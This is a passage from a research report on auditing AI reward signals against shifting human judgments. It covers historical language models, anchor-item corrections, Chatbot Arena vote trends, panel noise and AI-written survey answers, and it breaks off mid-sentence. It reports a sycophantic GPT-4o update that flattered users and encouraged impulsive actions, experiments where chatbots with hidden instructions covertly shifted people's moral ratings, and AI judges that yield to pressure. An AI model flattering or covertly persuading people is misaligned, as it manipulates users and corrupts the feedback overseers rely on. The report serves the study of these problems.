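| Model and cutoff | Earlier events: explained, with correct year | Earlier events: explained, any year | Later events: explained, with correct year | Later events: explained, any year |
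|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TypewriterLM, 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie, 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low figures for later events may understate how much later material leaked into the training text. TypewriterLM gave a full answer for only about one in sixteen of the events its training text should have covered, so it might also fail to reproduce most of any later material. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes in long-running series that the library catalogue had dated by the year the series began. They also warn that later social values may have leaked in undetected. That leak would matter most to someone measuring values, and a test on dated events cannot rule it out.

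Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, has more serious leaks. Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text, filtered to exclude anything from after 1930. An earlier, smaller version still identified Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The current version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

Talkie's conversational training is a further difficulty. Levine and colleagues first trained it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then trained it towards answers that a modern Claude model rated higher. They concede that this shaped its behavior anachronistically, and the smaller version ended up writing in lists. An auditor who asks the conversational version which of two answers is better may therefore get a preference partly learned from a modern AI judge, which is the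 kind of influence the snapshot was supposed to exclude.

The version of talkie without conversational training avoids this problem, and Chronologic gives some evidence in its favor. In one part of the test, models had to identify the words a period author had used to fill a gap in a text. Talkie was right 39.5% of the time, while a model with the same design trained on modern web text was right 18.2% of the time, so training on old text makes a difference. Commercial models were still better at writing free answers, and no model's representation of the period was fully persuasive.

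Even a model with no leaks would be weak evidence about past judgments. It predicts text, and a sentence can be common in old newspapers because people disapproved of what it describes. Books from Harvard's library make up nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text, which leaves out most of what people said and nearly all of what people outside Britain and the United States wrote. Yakura and colleagues, who used talkie in an experiment, caution that conversations with such a model do not establish what people of the time believed. An auditor can use a historical model to find questions worth checking in surveys and documents, but should not count its answers as human judgments.

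### What the Duke study found

People whose judgments are on record may change their standards within weeks. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested how this affects an AI system tuned to one round of human ratings. They recruited 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. In each of two rounds, every participant rated six AI-generated research ideas and one from a published paper, all in the same format. Participants scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings across both rounds.

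The idea from the published paper was the same in both rounds. It served as an anchor item, an unchanged item that people judge again at each date to reveal any shift in their standard. The AI ideas changed between rounds. A language model had generated 100 candidates for each participant, and an automated evaluator picked the best six. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues fitted this evaluator to that round's human ratings and used it to choose six ideas for the second round. If fitting it to those ratings had improved the choice of ideas, the new ones should have scored higher.

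They did score higher, by 0.29 points, but the unchanged idea rose by 0.44. Subtracting the anchor's shift from the change in other items is called re-anchoring:

corrected gain = change for AI ideas − change for the anchor item = 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

The figure in the study is −0.156, because these inputs are rounded. After the correction, no gain remained.

In the current version of the study, the rise in the anchor item is not statistically significant (P = 0.121). A change at least this large would turn up about one time in eight even if standards had stayed the same. An earlier version excluded three participants as outliers, leaving 57 researchers and 7,182 ratings, and reported an anchor rise of 0.61 points (P = 0.005), a raw gain of 0.28 and a corrected change of −0.33. The current version keeps everyone in its main analysis and also compares eight ways of treating outliers. Across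 these, the anchor's rise ranges from 0.31 to 0.48 points and its P value from 0.036 to 0.226, so whether the rise is significant depends on who stays in the sample.

A reader who thinks the anchor moved by chance could accept the raw gain of 0.29. The corrected estimate does not rule out a small benefit from tuning either, since its 95% confidence interval in the earlier version ran from −0.86 to 0.19. One repeated idea per person is a weak basis for a correction because individual ratings are noisy. By the earlier version's estimate, one person's rating had to change by about three points to be distinguishable from noise. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeated controls in every round and note that more of them would reduce this variance. Using four anchor items per judge instead of one would halve the error from rating individual items.

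A separate group of 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas twice. Their marks rose by 0.13 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that repeating the survey does not by itself raise ratings. The result also gives little support to the idea that researchers become more generous over time, since these 24 had the chance to do so too. But the interval is too wide to settle the matter, because it includes both zero and the main group's rise of 0.44 points.

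The earlier version also found no significant change in how much weight participants gave to each of the eight qualities. Like the Chatbot Arena voters who grew stricter, they may have shifted their standard without changing what they preferred. That possibility is a reason to store comparisons as well as ratings in a snapshot. The study does not attribute the shift to AI, but it does show that an auditor who compares absolute ratings from two dates needs anchor items, even when the dates are only weeks apart.

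### Objections and the use of a snapshot as an alarm

A snapshot contains no judgments on questions that nobody had asked when it was made. Labelers in 2022 compared written answers and did not say whether an AI agent should delete a colleague's files to finish a task. Historical language models can generate opinions on such questions, but nobody from the period gave them. The agreement score therefore applies only to uses of the system that resemble the archived items, and an auditor can report what share of current use that is. For the rest, the auditor needs new human judgments.

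Critics also object that a snapshot preserves old errors. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, shows how bad these can be. When the researchers entered a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The prompt invited this, and a larger model given a neutral opening wrote a harmless birth notice. But the prejudice was in the sources, and the researchers argue that suppressing it would make the models less useful for historical work. Qiu and colleagues object that preference data collected today also contain moral blind spots that nobody has yet recognized, and that an AI system trained to match the data could help keep them in place. They point to the abolition of slavery as a change that a fixed set of values would have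 counted as an error.

The third objection is that earlier technology had already influenced the judges. The labelers of 2022 had spent years with social media and recommended videos, and the readers of 1913 had newspapers whose owners had their own agendas. No record of human judgment is free of such influence, but a 2022 snapshot can still show that a reward signal has moved since then. The influence is a problem only if the auditor also claims that the 2022 judgments were the right standard. Someone worried about recommender systems in particular can add an older record, such as the survey waves of the 1980s and 1990s, and check whether the reward signal has moved away from both.

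The main reply to all these objections is to use the snapshot as an alarm, not a target. A developer who trains a reward signal to match old judgments risks reward lock-in, in which the AI system holds people to views they would otherwise have abandoned. An auditor who uses the snapshot as an alarm only learns where to look. Before the test, the auditor decides how large a fall in agreement will trigger a review, based on how often the original labelers contradicted themselves. If agreement falls by more than that, people read the items on which the reward signal's preference has reversed.

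In the example with 1,000 items, the new reward model lost 70 matches. Suppose each of those 70 items pairs a blunt answer with a gentle one, as in the case of the man who wants antibiotics for a cold, and the new model switched to the gentle answer in 55 of them. If bluntness had nothing to do with the changes, the switches should go about equally in both directions. The auditor can investigate this imbalance and may find a new source of training data that rewards soothing answers. Or the reviewers may decide that the old labelers were needlessly harsh and the new reward model is better, in which case they record the reason and leave the model as it is.

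An alarm based on agreement with past judgments will miss errors that never changed. If labelers in 2022 preferred confident answers to accurate ones and the reward signal still scores confident answers higher, agreement stays high and the alarm doesn't go off. Developers can also tune to the snapshot accidentally. A developer who trains twenty candidate reward models and releases the one with the best snapshot score has done this, even if no archived item entered the training data. To prevent it, the auditor can keep the scores on the sealed items private until the developer has chosen which candidate to release.

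## Measuring against people today

A historical snapshot can show that a reward signal has moved, but labels from 2022 don't come from people affected by the AI systems of 2026. An auditor who gives up that fixed standard can instead ask a present-day panel, whose members are affected by these systems and know what they need now.

### The case for living judges

Suppose a woman asks about antibiotics and prefers a gentle answer to a blunt one. An auditor needs a reason to overrule her in favor of a labeler who chose the blunt answer in 2022. The labeler never met her, and she is the one who has to use the advice. AI may have influenced her taste, but so did her parents, friends and newspapers, and people do not normally lose the right to decide for themselves because their tastes were influenced. A defender of present-day panels need only argue that nobody else has a better claim to decide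 what serves people, even if people sometimes judge badly.

People today can also judge new situations that no archive covers, and they may have learned from experience. Someone who has used assistants for four years has probably acted on a confident answer that turned out to be wrong. If that person now marks down confident answers given without evidence, a comparison with 2022 labels would count what they learned as drift.

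The argument from standing supports letting people decide about their own lives. It is weaker for most real panels, because a typical panelist is paid by the hour to judge answers to other people's questions. How much weaker depends on how the auditor collects the judgments.

### Panels, votes and ratings

A recruited panel gives the auditor the most control, because the auditor chooses the people, the items and the instructions, and can bring the same people back. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a way for panelists to judge on their own behalf. Its 87 participants, recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal details. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred that answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer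 without such details in 41.9%. Automated judges chose the personalized answers substantially more often than the participants did.

Live votes are far more numerous. Visitors to Chatbot Arena bring their own questions, so they have some interest in the answers. But these visitors are self-selected, and an auditor cannot make them judge the same item again.

User ratings, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, come from real use and cost almost nothing to collect. But users choose whether to rate an answer, and a thumbs-up shows only that the answer pleased someone, not that it was better than an alternative. Ratings alone therefore cannot provide an agreement score.

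A recruited panel is the best of these options for a yearly measurement. Most of its items should come from current use of the AI system. The rest should be anchor items from earlier rounds and items that the same people judge again a few days later. Chen and colleagues suggest asking in every comparison which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of presentation and rewording some items, because an answer that changes with the order or wording may not express a real preference. They also describe how judges can understand a word differently, which repeated items cannot catch. One judge may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can still answer consistently. The instructions should define such words, or the auditor should ask judges how they interpreted them.

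The panel also has to be large enough. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of judgments needed to detect a preference between two options:

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance from an even split. The values 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real preference. If people choose the gentle answer 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the auditor needs about 731 judgments.

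Lee advises estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. But with 50 judgments the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the pilot can't distinguish 56% from an even split. It is safer to decide beforehand on the smallest preference that would matter. Measuring a change takes even more judgments because both rounds have sampling error. Detecting a six-point change between two separate panels takes about 1,460 judgments from each if opinion is close to evenly divided. These figures assume independent judgments, so 70 judgments from one person provide less information than one judgment each from 70 people.

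### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

A large enough panel can still mislead if its members become harder to please. Chen and colleagues tested for this using the public voting log of Chatbot Arena. Voters there read two answers, then pick a winner, call it a tie or choose "both are bad". They see the models' names only after voting.

A simple model shows why these verdicts can change in different ways. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and let r be the lowest quality the voter accepts. The voter rejects both answers when

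max(q_A, q_B) < r

If at least one answer is good enough, the voter picks the better one. A higher r therefore produces more "both are bad" votes even if the voter's preference between the answers stays the same.

To detect a change in r, Chen and colleagues had to rule out changes in the AI models. They kept only votes on pairs in which both models were fixed, either because the vendor had published a dated version or because anyone could download the model's weights. They dropped 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that could refer to different models at different times. This left 1,260,967 of about 1.8 million blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of models. They then fitted the equation

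"both are bad" vote = α_pair + β × months since May 2023 + error

The term α_pair gives each pair its own starting level, so a pair of weak models can have a high rejection rate throughout without affecting the result. Only changes in the verdicts on the same two models contribute to β.

The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), compared with an average rejection rate of 17.1%. The rise is also visible without a regression. Fourteen of the pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

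The ranking of the models was much steadier. In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those for one answer over the other) had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Over the roughly seven months of 2024 data, that allows for a change in the share of up to 1.9 points either way, compared with a rise of about 14 points in "both are bad" votes. In the early months of the 2023 data, when there were few votes on a small set of models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, and it never fully recovered. The claim of a stable ranking therefore depends on the 2024 data, which contain 92% of the votes.

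A stable ranking also does not prove that people's tastes stayed the same. Voters could have come to prefer gentler answers without changing how often the stronger model won, and the log contains no text to check this against.

#### Changed voters or changed conditions

Chen and colleagues tracked the same voters over time to test whether rejections had risen only because new voters were harsher than the ones they replaced. Among 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared the same identifier's votes on the same pair of models, the rise was 2.30 points, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes and is less precise. Newcomers were harsher too, with the chance that a voter's first recorded vote on a given pair was "both are bad" rising by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. An auditor would have seen a rise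 with either a stable panel or a fresh one. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one identifier can cover a whole household or office.

Voting conditions could also have changed. The table shows how much of the rise remained after Chen and colleagues accounted for the main possible changes.

| Possible explanation | Test | Remaining rise, points a month |
|---|---|---:|
| People asked different or harder questions | Adjust for language, subject, difficulty and length of conversation | 1.57 |
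| People asked different or harder questions | Use only easy English questions with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Companies ran the fixed models differently | Use only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| The website changed | Compare votes only within the periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Traffic surged in the last week | Drop that week | 1.56 |

Some of these figures are well below 1.71, but none is near zero. Unrecorded features of the questions could still affect the rise, but by one calculation they would have to matter about 36 times as much as the recorded features to explain it away. That multiple falls to 2.7 assuming that a complete description of the questions and conversations could explain 10% of the variation in votes, compared with the 2% that the recorded features explain.

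Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI improved. Their data fit this explanation but cannot establish it, because the average strength of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line with time, and many other influences may have done the same. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, so any effect must build up more slowly. The votes also cannot show whether people demanded more or only noticed more flaws.

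Raw approval was a poor guide to progress. Based on ratings computed from the site's votes, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

### Correcting for a shift in standards

Chen and colleagues used whole models as anchors to correct for the rising standard. They re-anchored the verdicts on each frequently judged model in four steps:

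1. Set aside every pair that includes the model.
2. On the remaining fixed pairs, estimate how much more often people voted "both are bad" in each month than at the start.
3. Subtract each month's estimate from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. Estimate the trend in what remains.

Suppose rejections on a model's own pairs rise from 15% to 23% over five months, while rejections on the other pairs rise by 7 points. The corrected change is 8 − 7 = 1 point. The auditor estimates the general shift from the other pairs alone because including the model's own pairs would mix any real fault in the model into the estimate, and the auditor would then subtract part of that fault.

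Eighteen models had enough votes for this test. Before the correction, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so most, but not all, of the shift was common to all the models. The month effects came from many thousands of votes, a much firmer basis than the Duke study had with one repeated idea per person.

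Re-anchoring can also hide a change the auditor wants to know about. Suppose people who used to ask for limericks start relying on assistants for contracts, and answers that once satisfied them no longer do. Rejections rise for every fixed model, the month effects absorb the rise, and the corrected figures show no change, even though the models now serve people less well. Chen and colleagues accept that not all drift should be removed, and they advise reporting both the corrected figure, which compares models by a constant standard, and the raw figure, which shows how well the models satisfy people now.

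An agreement score that uses only comparisons seldom needs this correction, because people who become stricter judge both answers more strictly. A change in taste, however, can change which answer they prefer. In the invented example from the start of the report, the panel preferred the blunt answer in seven of ten comparisons in 2022 and in four of the same ten in 2026. If an auditor used those comparisons as anchor items and subtracted the shift from the panel's other choices, the result would roughly restore the 2022 standard, which a snapshot supplies more directly. For comparisons, it is better to report the shift on anchor items separately than to subtract it.

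### How often people contradict themselves

A change between two rounds means little if the same people would have changed as many answers within two weeks. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues shows how to measure this noise floor. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients, and the same six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients' features and the side of the screen each patient appeared on, so that participants would not recognize the repeats. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and so judged each repeated case at least six times.

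The study's instability rate of 6% to 20% is the share of answers that differed from the participant's usual answer to the same case. Consistency fell on harder cases, when participants weighed more features and, slightly, when they took longer to decide, so some of the instability seems to come from real difficulty rather than carelessness. People who return for three sessions may be more conscientious than most, in which case an ordinary panel would be less consistent.

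These percentages translate into a limit on agreement. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will match with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

At 94%, the figure is 0.89. An auditor who sees 32% of answers to a hard question change between two rounds may therefore be seeing only noise.

People's judgments of AI answers can be just as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the difference is a good reason to record how strongly people prefer an answer.

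Noise alone should not push a panel's answers in one direction, so an auditor can check whether more panelists switch one way than the other, as with the snapshot. If 100 panelists change their answer and 70 of them switch from blunt to gentle, the result is four standard errors from an even split and needs an explanation other than noise.

Noise also affects the reward model. Keswani and colleagues trained small models to predict each participant's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. In three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew with the number of comparisons since the training session. A reward model can therefore appear to drift within days because the people it learned from are inconsistent.

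#### Choice blindness

People may not even notice when someone swaps their choice for the one they rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 Prolific participants each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the comparisons, participants had to explain their choice on a page that normally showed only the answer they had picked. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not report 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, but praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate when it was shown instead.

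The swap came after the choice, so it did not alter any recorded preference. Participants saw only one answer on the second page, and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. About 40% showed some awareness of it, either in their explanations or in a final questionnaire. The result is therefore weak evidence that the original choices were meaningless, but better evidence that a fluent explanation does not show a firm preference. This matters to an auditor who plans to use panelists' reasons to interpret a change.

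Wu also trained reward models on a public dataset with some of its human labels reversed at random. With 10% of the labels reversed, accuracy on unaltered test choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the model switched its preference on 11% of the test pairs. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them, choosing the model's highest-scoring answer from as many as 64 was no better than choosing at random, but the model's score for the chosen answer still rose with the number of candidates.

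An agreement score can stay nearly level while a reward signal deteriorates. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers is more sensitive. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for a small reward model and about 33% for a larger one. An auditor can report this gap alongside the agreement score. Wu did not show that choice blindness corrupts labels at rates close to these in practice.

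AI judges would not be a safe replacement for the panel. When Wu told 13 language models that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model switched to that answer 91.4% of the time.

### Panel answers written by AI

Some panelists ask a chatbot to answer for them. The best measurement of how often this happens comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place during a study and contributed to an answer. They found such conversations for 1.00% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over time.

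ChatGPT use varied widely from person to person. About 68% of the 408 had used it on a study at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. Just over half of those submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers does not check. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the affected submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions were known to forbid AI.

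The true rate could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services that Sehgal and colleagues could not observe. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week are probably more likely than others to use it on a study.

Other estimates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked Prolific participants in Germany whether they used AI to answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text, in the written answers, but they could not confirm their suspicions. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* is about AI agents that can complete whole surveys unaided. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) gives that study's main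 results and notes that Prolific funded the work and built the detection tool.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | People who had ever used ChatGPT on a Prolific study | 68% |
| *Hybrid Panels* | German Prolific participants who reported using AI to answer | 6% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific participants with a suspected AI-written answer | under 10% |
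| Xu and Malkin | Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk with a suspected AI-written answer | over 80% |
| Retraction Watch | Flagged responses from 12 survey companies | under 1% |
| Retraction Watch | Flagged responses from a 13th company | about 16% |

The choice of supplier clearly matters, and a short calculation shows how much. Let c be the share of panel judgments that come from AI, h the reward signal's agreement with real human judgments, and a its agreement with the AI-written ones. The auditor will measure

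(1 − c)h + ca

Suppose the reward signal agrees with 70% of the judgments panelists make themselves (h) and 95% of those they take from a chatbot (a), which is plausible if the chatbots learned from feedback similar to the reward signal's. If 1% of judgments come from AI, measured agreement is 70.25%, which is close enough to h for most purposes. At 10% it is 72.5%, and at 80% it is 90%. If AI use grew between two rounds, the reward signal would therefore appear to be getting closer to people even if its agreement with them hadn't changed.

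It is hard to detect AI use by judges who only click on an answer. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers about free-text studies. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had seen AI-written responses, and those 44 most often cited an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion as signs. An auditor who collects only choices can't check writing style and has little evidence beyond timing, so adding a few written questions helps.

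It is unclear how well simple prohibitions work. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it, but the rate on Prolific was low even without the request. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste led to worse data. A few people account for most AI use, so limiting how many judgments each person contributes is an easy precaution. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining warning signs about each worker across many studies. Removing the 5% of workers with the most affected submissions would have cut the overall rate of affected submissions in their data from 1.00% to 0.40%, although a platform would first have to identify those workers.

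### When users reward flattery

Even honest feedback from real users can mislead a developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

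OpenAI finished releasing the new model on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had led the company to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, besides complimenting users, the new model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The A/B test judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also helped to train it. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will pass such a test. An auditor who compared the reward signal only with user ratings could have found that agreement had improved. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made together, and the company has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. It says ratings are often useful, since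 a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A defender of present-day judgment can point out that feedback from living people also helped expose the problem within days, and can blame the problem on asking people for a quick reaction to one answer at a time. OpenAI came close to saying this in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, where it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it won't help if they get used to the flattery and remain satisfied with it.

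OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. An auditor can similarly include items whose more pleasing answer is known to be wrong, such as a warm reply agreeing that antibiotics will cure a cold. If the panel and the reward signal both come to prefer that reply, the agreement score will stay high, but the auditor will have evidence that both have moved in the wrong direction.

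## Estimating how far AI has changed the people who judge

A present-day panel can show that people have come to prefer gentler answers, but not whether AI caused the change. To determine that, the auditor needs to know what people would have preferred after the same four years without AI. Nobody can observe this no-AI counterfactual directly.

### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

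Let Y₁ be the share of comparisons in which today's panel prefers the blunt answer, and let Y₀ be the share in which the same people would prefer it without AI's influence. The induced change is Y₁ − Y₀. A before-and-after comparison subtracts the share from 2022, B, instead:

Y₁ − B = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₀ − B)

The second bracket covers everything else that happened in those years, such as a public health campaign or a change in who joins panels. In the invented example of blunt and gentle answers, B is 70% and Y₁ is 40%. If the share would have fallen to 60% without AI, then AI accounts for 20 of the 30 points. If it would have risen to 80%, AI accounts for 40 points, which is more than the observed 30-point drop.

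People's stated values can drift within half an hour, even without AI. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults write advice about three dilemmas and complete a questionnaire about their values after each. Fifty of them never chatted with an AI model, yet their answers moved gradually towards personal interests and away from social ones. A before-and-after comparison of the people who did chat would also have included that drift in the measured effect of AI.

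"Without AI" can also mean either that a person does not use AI or that nobody does. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still work with people who use one all day. Most experiments estimate the effect of a person's own use, but the no-AI counterfactual should also exclude the effects of other people's use.

### Simulating influence from records of past choices

One approach is to learn from existing records how people's preferences change, then simulate how they would have changed under a different system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for recommenders, the systems that choose which videos or news stories each user sees. The paper represents a user's preferences at time t as a vector (a list of numbers), u_t, and an item of content as another vector, x_t. The item's value to the user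 is u_tᵀx_t, which is large when the two vectors point in the same direction.

The method has three steps:

1. Collect records of the menus that past recommenders offered and the items that users picked.
2. Train a model to read a user's history and predict their next preferences. Nobody can observe preferences, so the model learns by predicting the user's actual choices, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
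3. Simulate a new recommender. It offers a menu, the model simulates a choice and adds it to the history, and the cycle repeats.

The simulation predicts how users' preferences would change, but the designer still needs something to compare the predictions with. Carroll and colleagues use two references, which they call "safe shifts" because they trust them not to be especially harmful. One is the user's initial preferences, as in a historical snapshot. The other is the natural shift, which is how the user's preferences would have changed without a recommender. Ideally, this would describe people who could see all the available content and choose freely among it. No data exist on such people, so Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks items at random as an approximation.

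They measure the distance between the preferences that a recommender π produces and the safe ones by

D = Σ_t E[x_tᵀu_t^π − x_tᵀu_t^safe]

where x_t is the item the user picks under π and E is an average over the possible outcomes. The formula takes the value of each item to the person the recommender has shaped and subtracts its value to the person they would otherwise have been. In the earlier example of Bob, conspiracy content is worth 100 to influenced Bob and −100 to natural Bob, so each step adds 200 to the distance.

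Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They made users with certain preferences more predictable and therefore easier to keep engaged, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users towards those preferences. The table compares a recommender trained for short-term engagement, one trained for long-term engagement, and one that is also rewarded for items the user would have valued under both references. The distances are calculated from the totals Carroll and colleagues report.

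| Recommender | Engagement | Distance from initial preferences | Distance from natural shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Long-term, with credit for safe shifts | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

The long-term recommender engaged and changed users the most. Users who received random items changed in the opposite direction. Rewarding the system for staying close to safe shifts removed most of the effect but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might consider significant.

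The negative figure means the items suited users' initial preferences better than their later ones. Because D can be negative, it is not a distance in the everyday sense. It can also be near zero even if a user's preferences changed a great deal, provided the recommender's items suit both the initial and later preferences.

These results use the simulated users' true preferences, which no auditor would have. When Carroll and colleagues evaluated the same long-term recommender with their learned model, they estimated the distance from the natural shift at 3.53 instead of 8.58. For the version with credit for safe shifts, they estimated 1.54 instead of 0.71. These estimates rank the two recommenders correctly, which is enough for choosing between them, but the estimate for the larger shift is less than half the true value. An auditor who wants to subtract AI's effect from a panel's judgments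 also needs an accurate estimate of its size.

A random feed is also a debatable stand-in, since a person who gets one still spends the evening on a feed. Random answers are an even worse stand-in for a chatbot, because nobody would keep using an assistant that gave them. A search engine or a knowledgeable friend would be closer to what people would otherwise consult, and the estimate depends on which one the auditor picks.

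### What a chatbot can do when it tries to persuade

Experiments on people do not need a model of how preferences change. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above five on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below five.

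Only 26 participants received arguments in both directions and returned two weeks later. Their average ratings were:

| Acts discussed with | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot arguing for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot arguing for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control chatbot | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice the attempt.

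Part of the movement could be regression to the mean. People who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one next time even when nobody argues with them, and the chatbot tried to raise exactly those low ratings. The flat control average does not rule this out, because it combines high and low starting ratings whose movements would cancel. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. The most convincing check would compare acts with the same starting ratings in both conditions.

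Randomly assigning which argument people hear avoids the problem. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that weighed overall consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were smaller but still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73.

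That experiment had no AI-free group, so it mainly measures how far two chatbots can make people's judgments differ. A second experiment, with 274 people, added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on following rules and 0.75 lower on weighing consequences. The other chatbot raised scores on weighing consequences by 0.67 standard deviations.

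Lyu and colleagues then asked participants for their views on 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not promoted, including mandatory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. They estimate that the rule-based chatbot made people less likely to vote for each policy by strengthening their attachment to moral rules. The link between moral inclinations and votes relies on a statistical model, because the study did not assign moral inclinations at random. Still, the result is a reason for auditors to test topics beyond those people usually discuss with AI.

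### Eight weeks of covert argument

These experiments paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot that had instructions to change their minds. In ordinary use the topic may never come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant, with web search and voice chat, and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 users at random into three groups:

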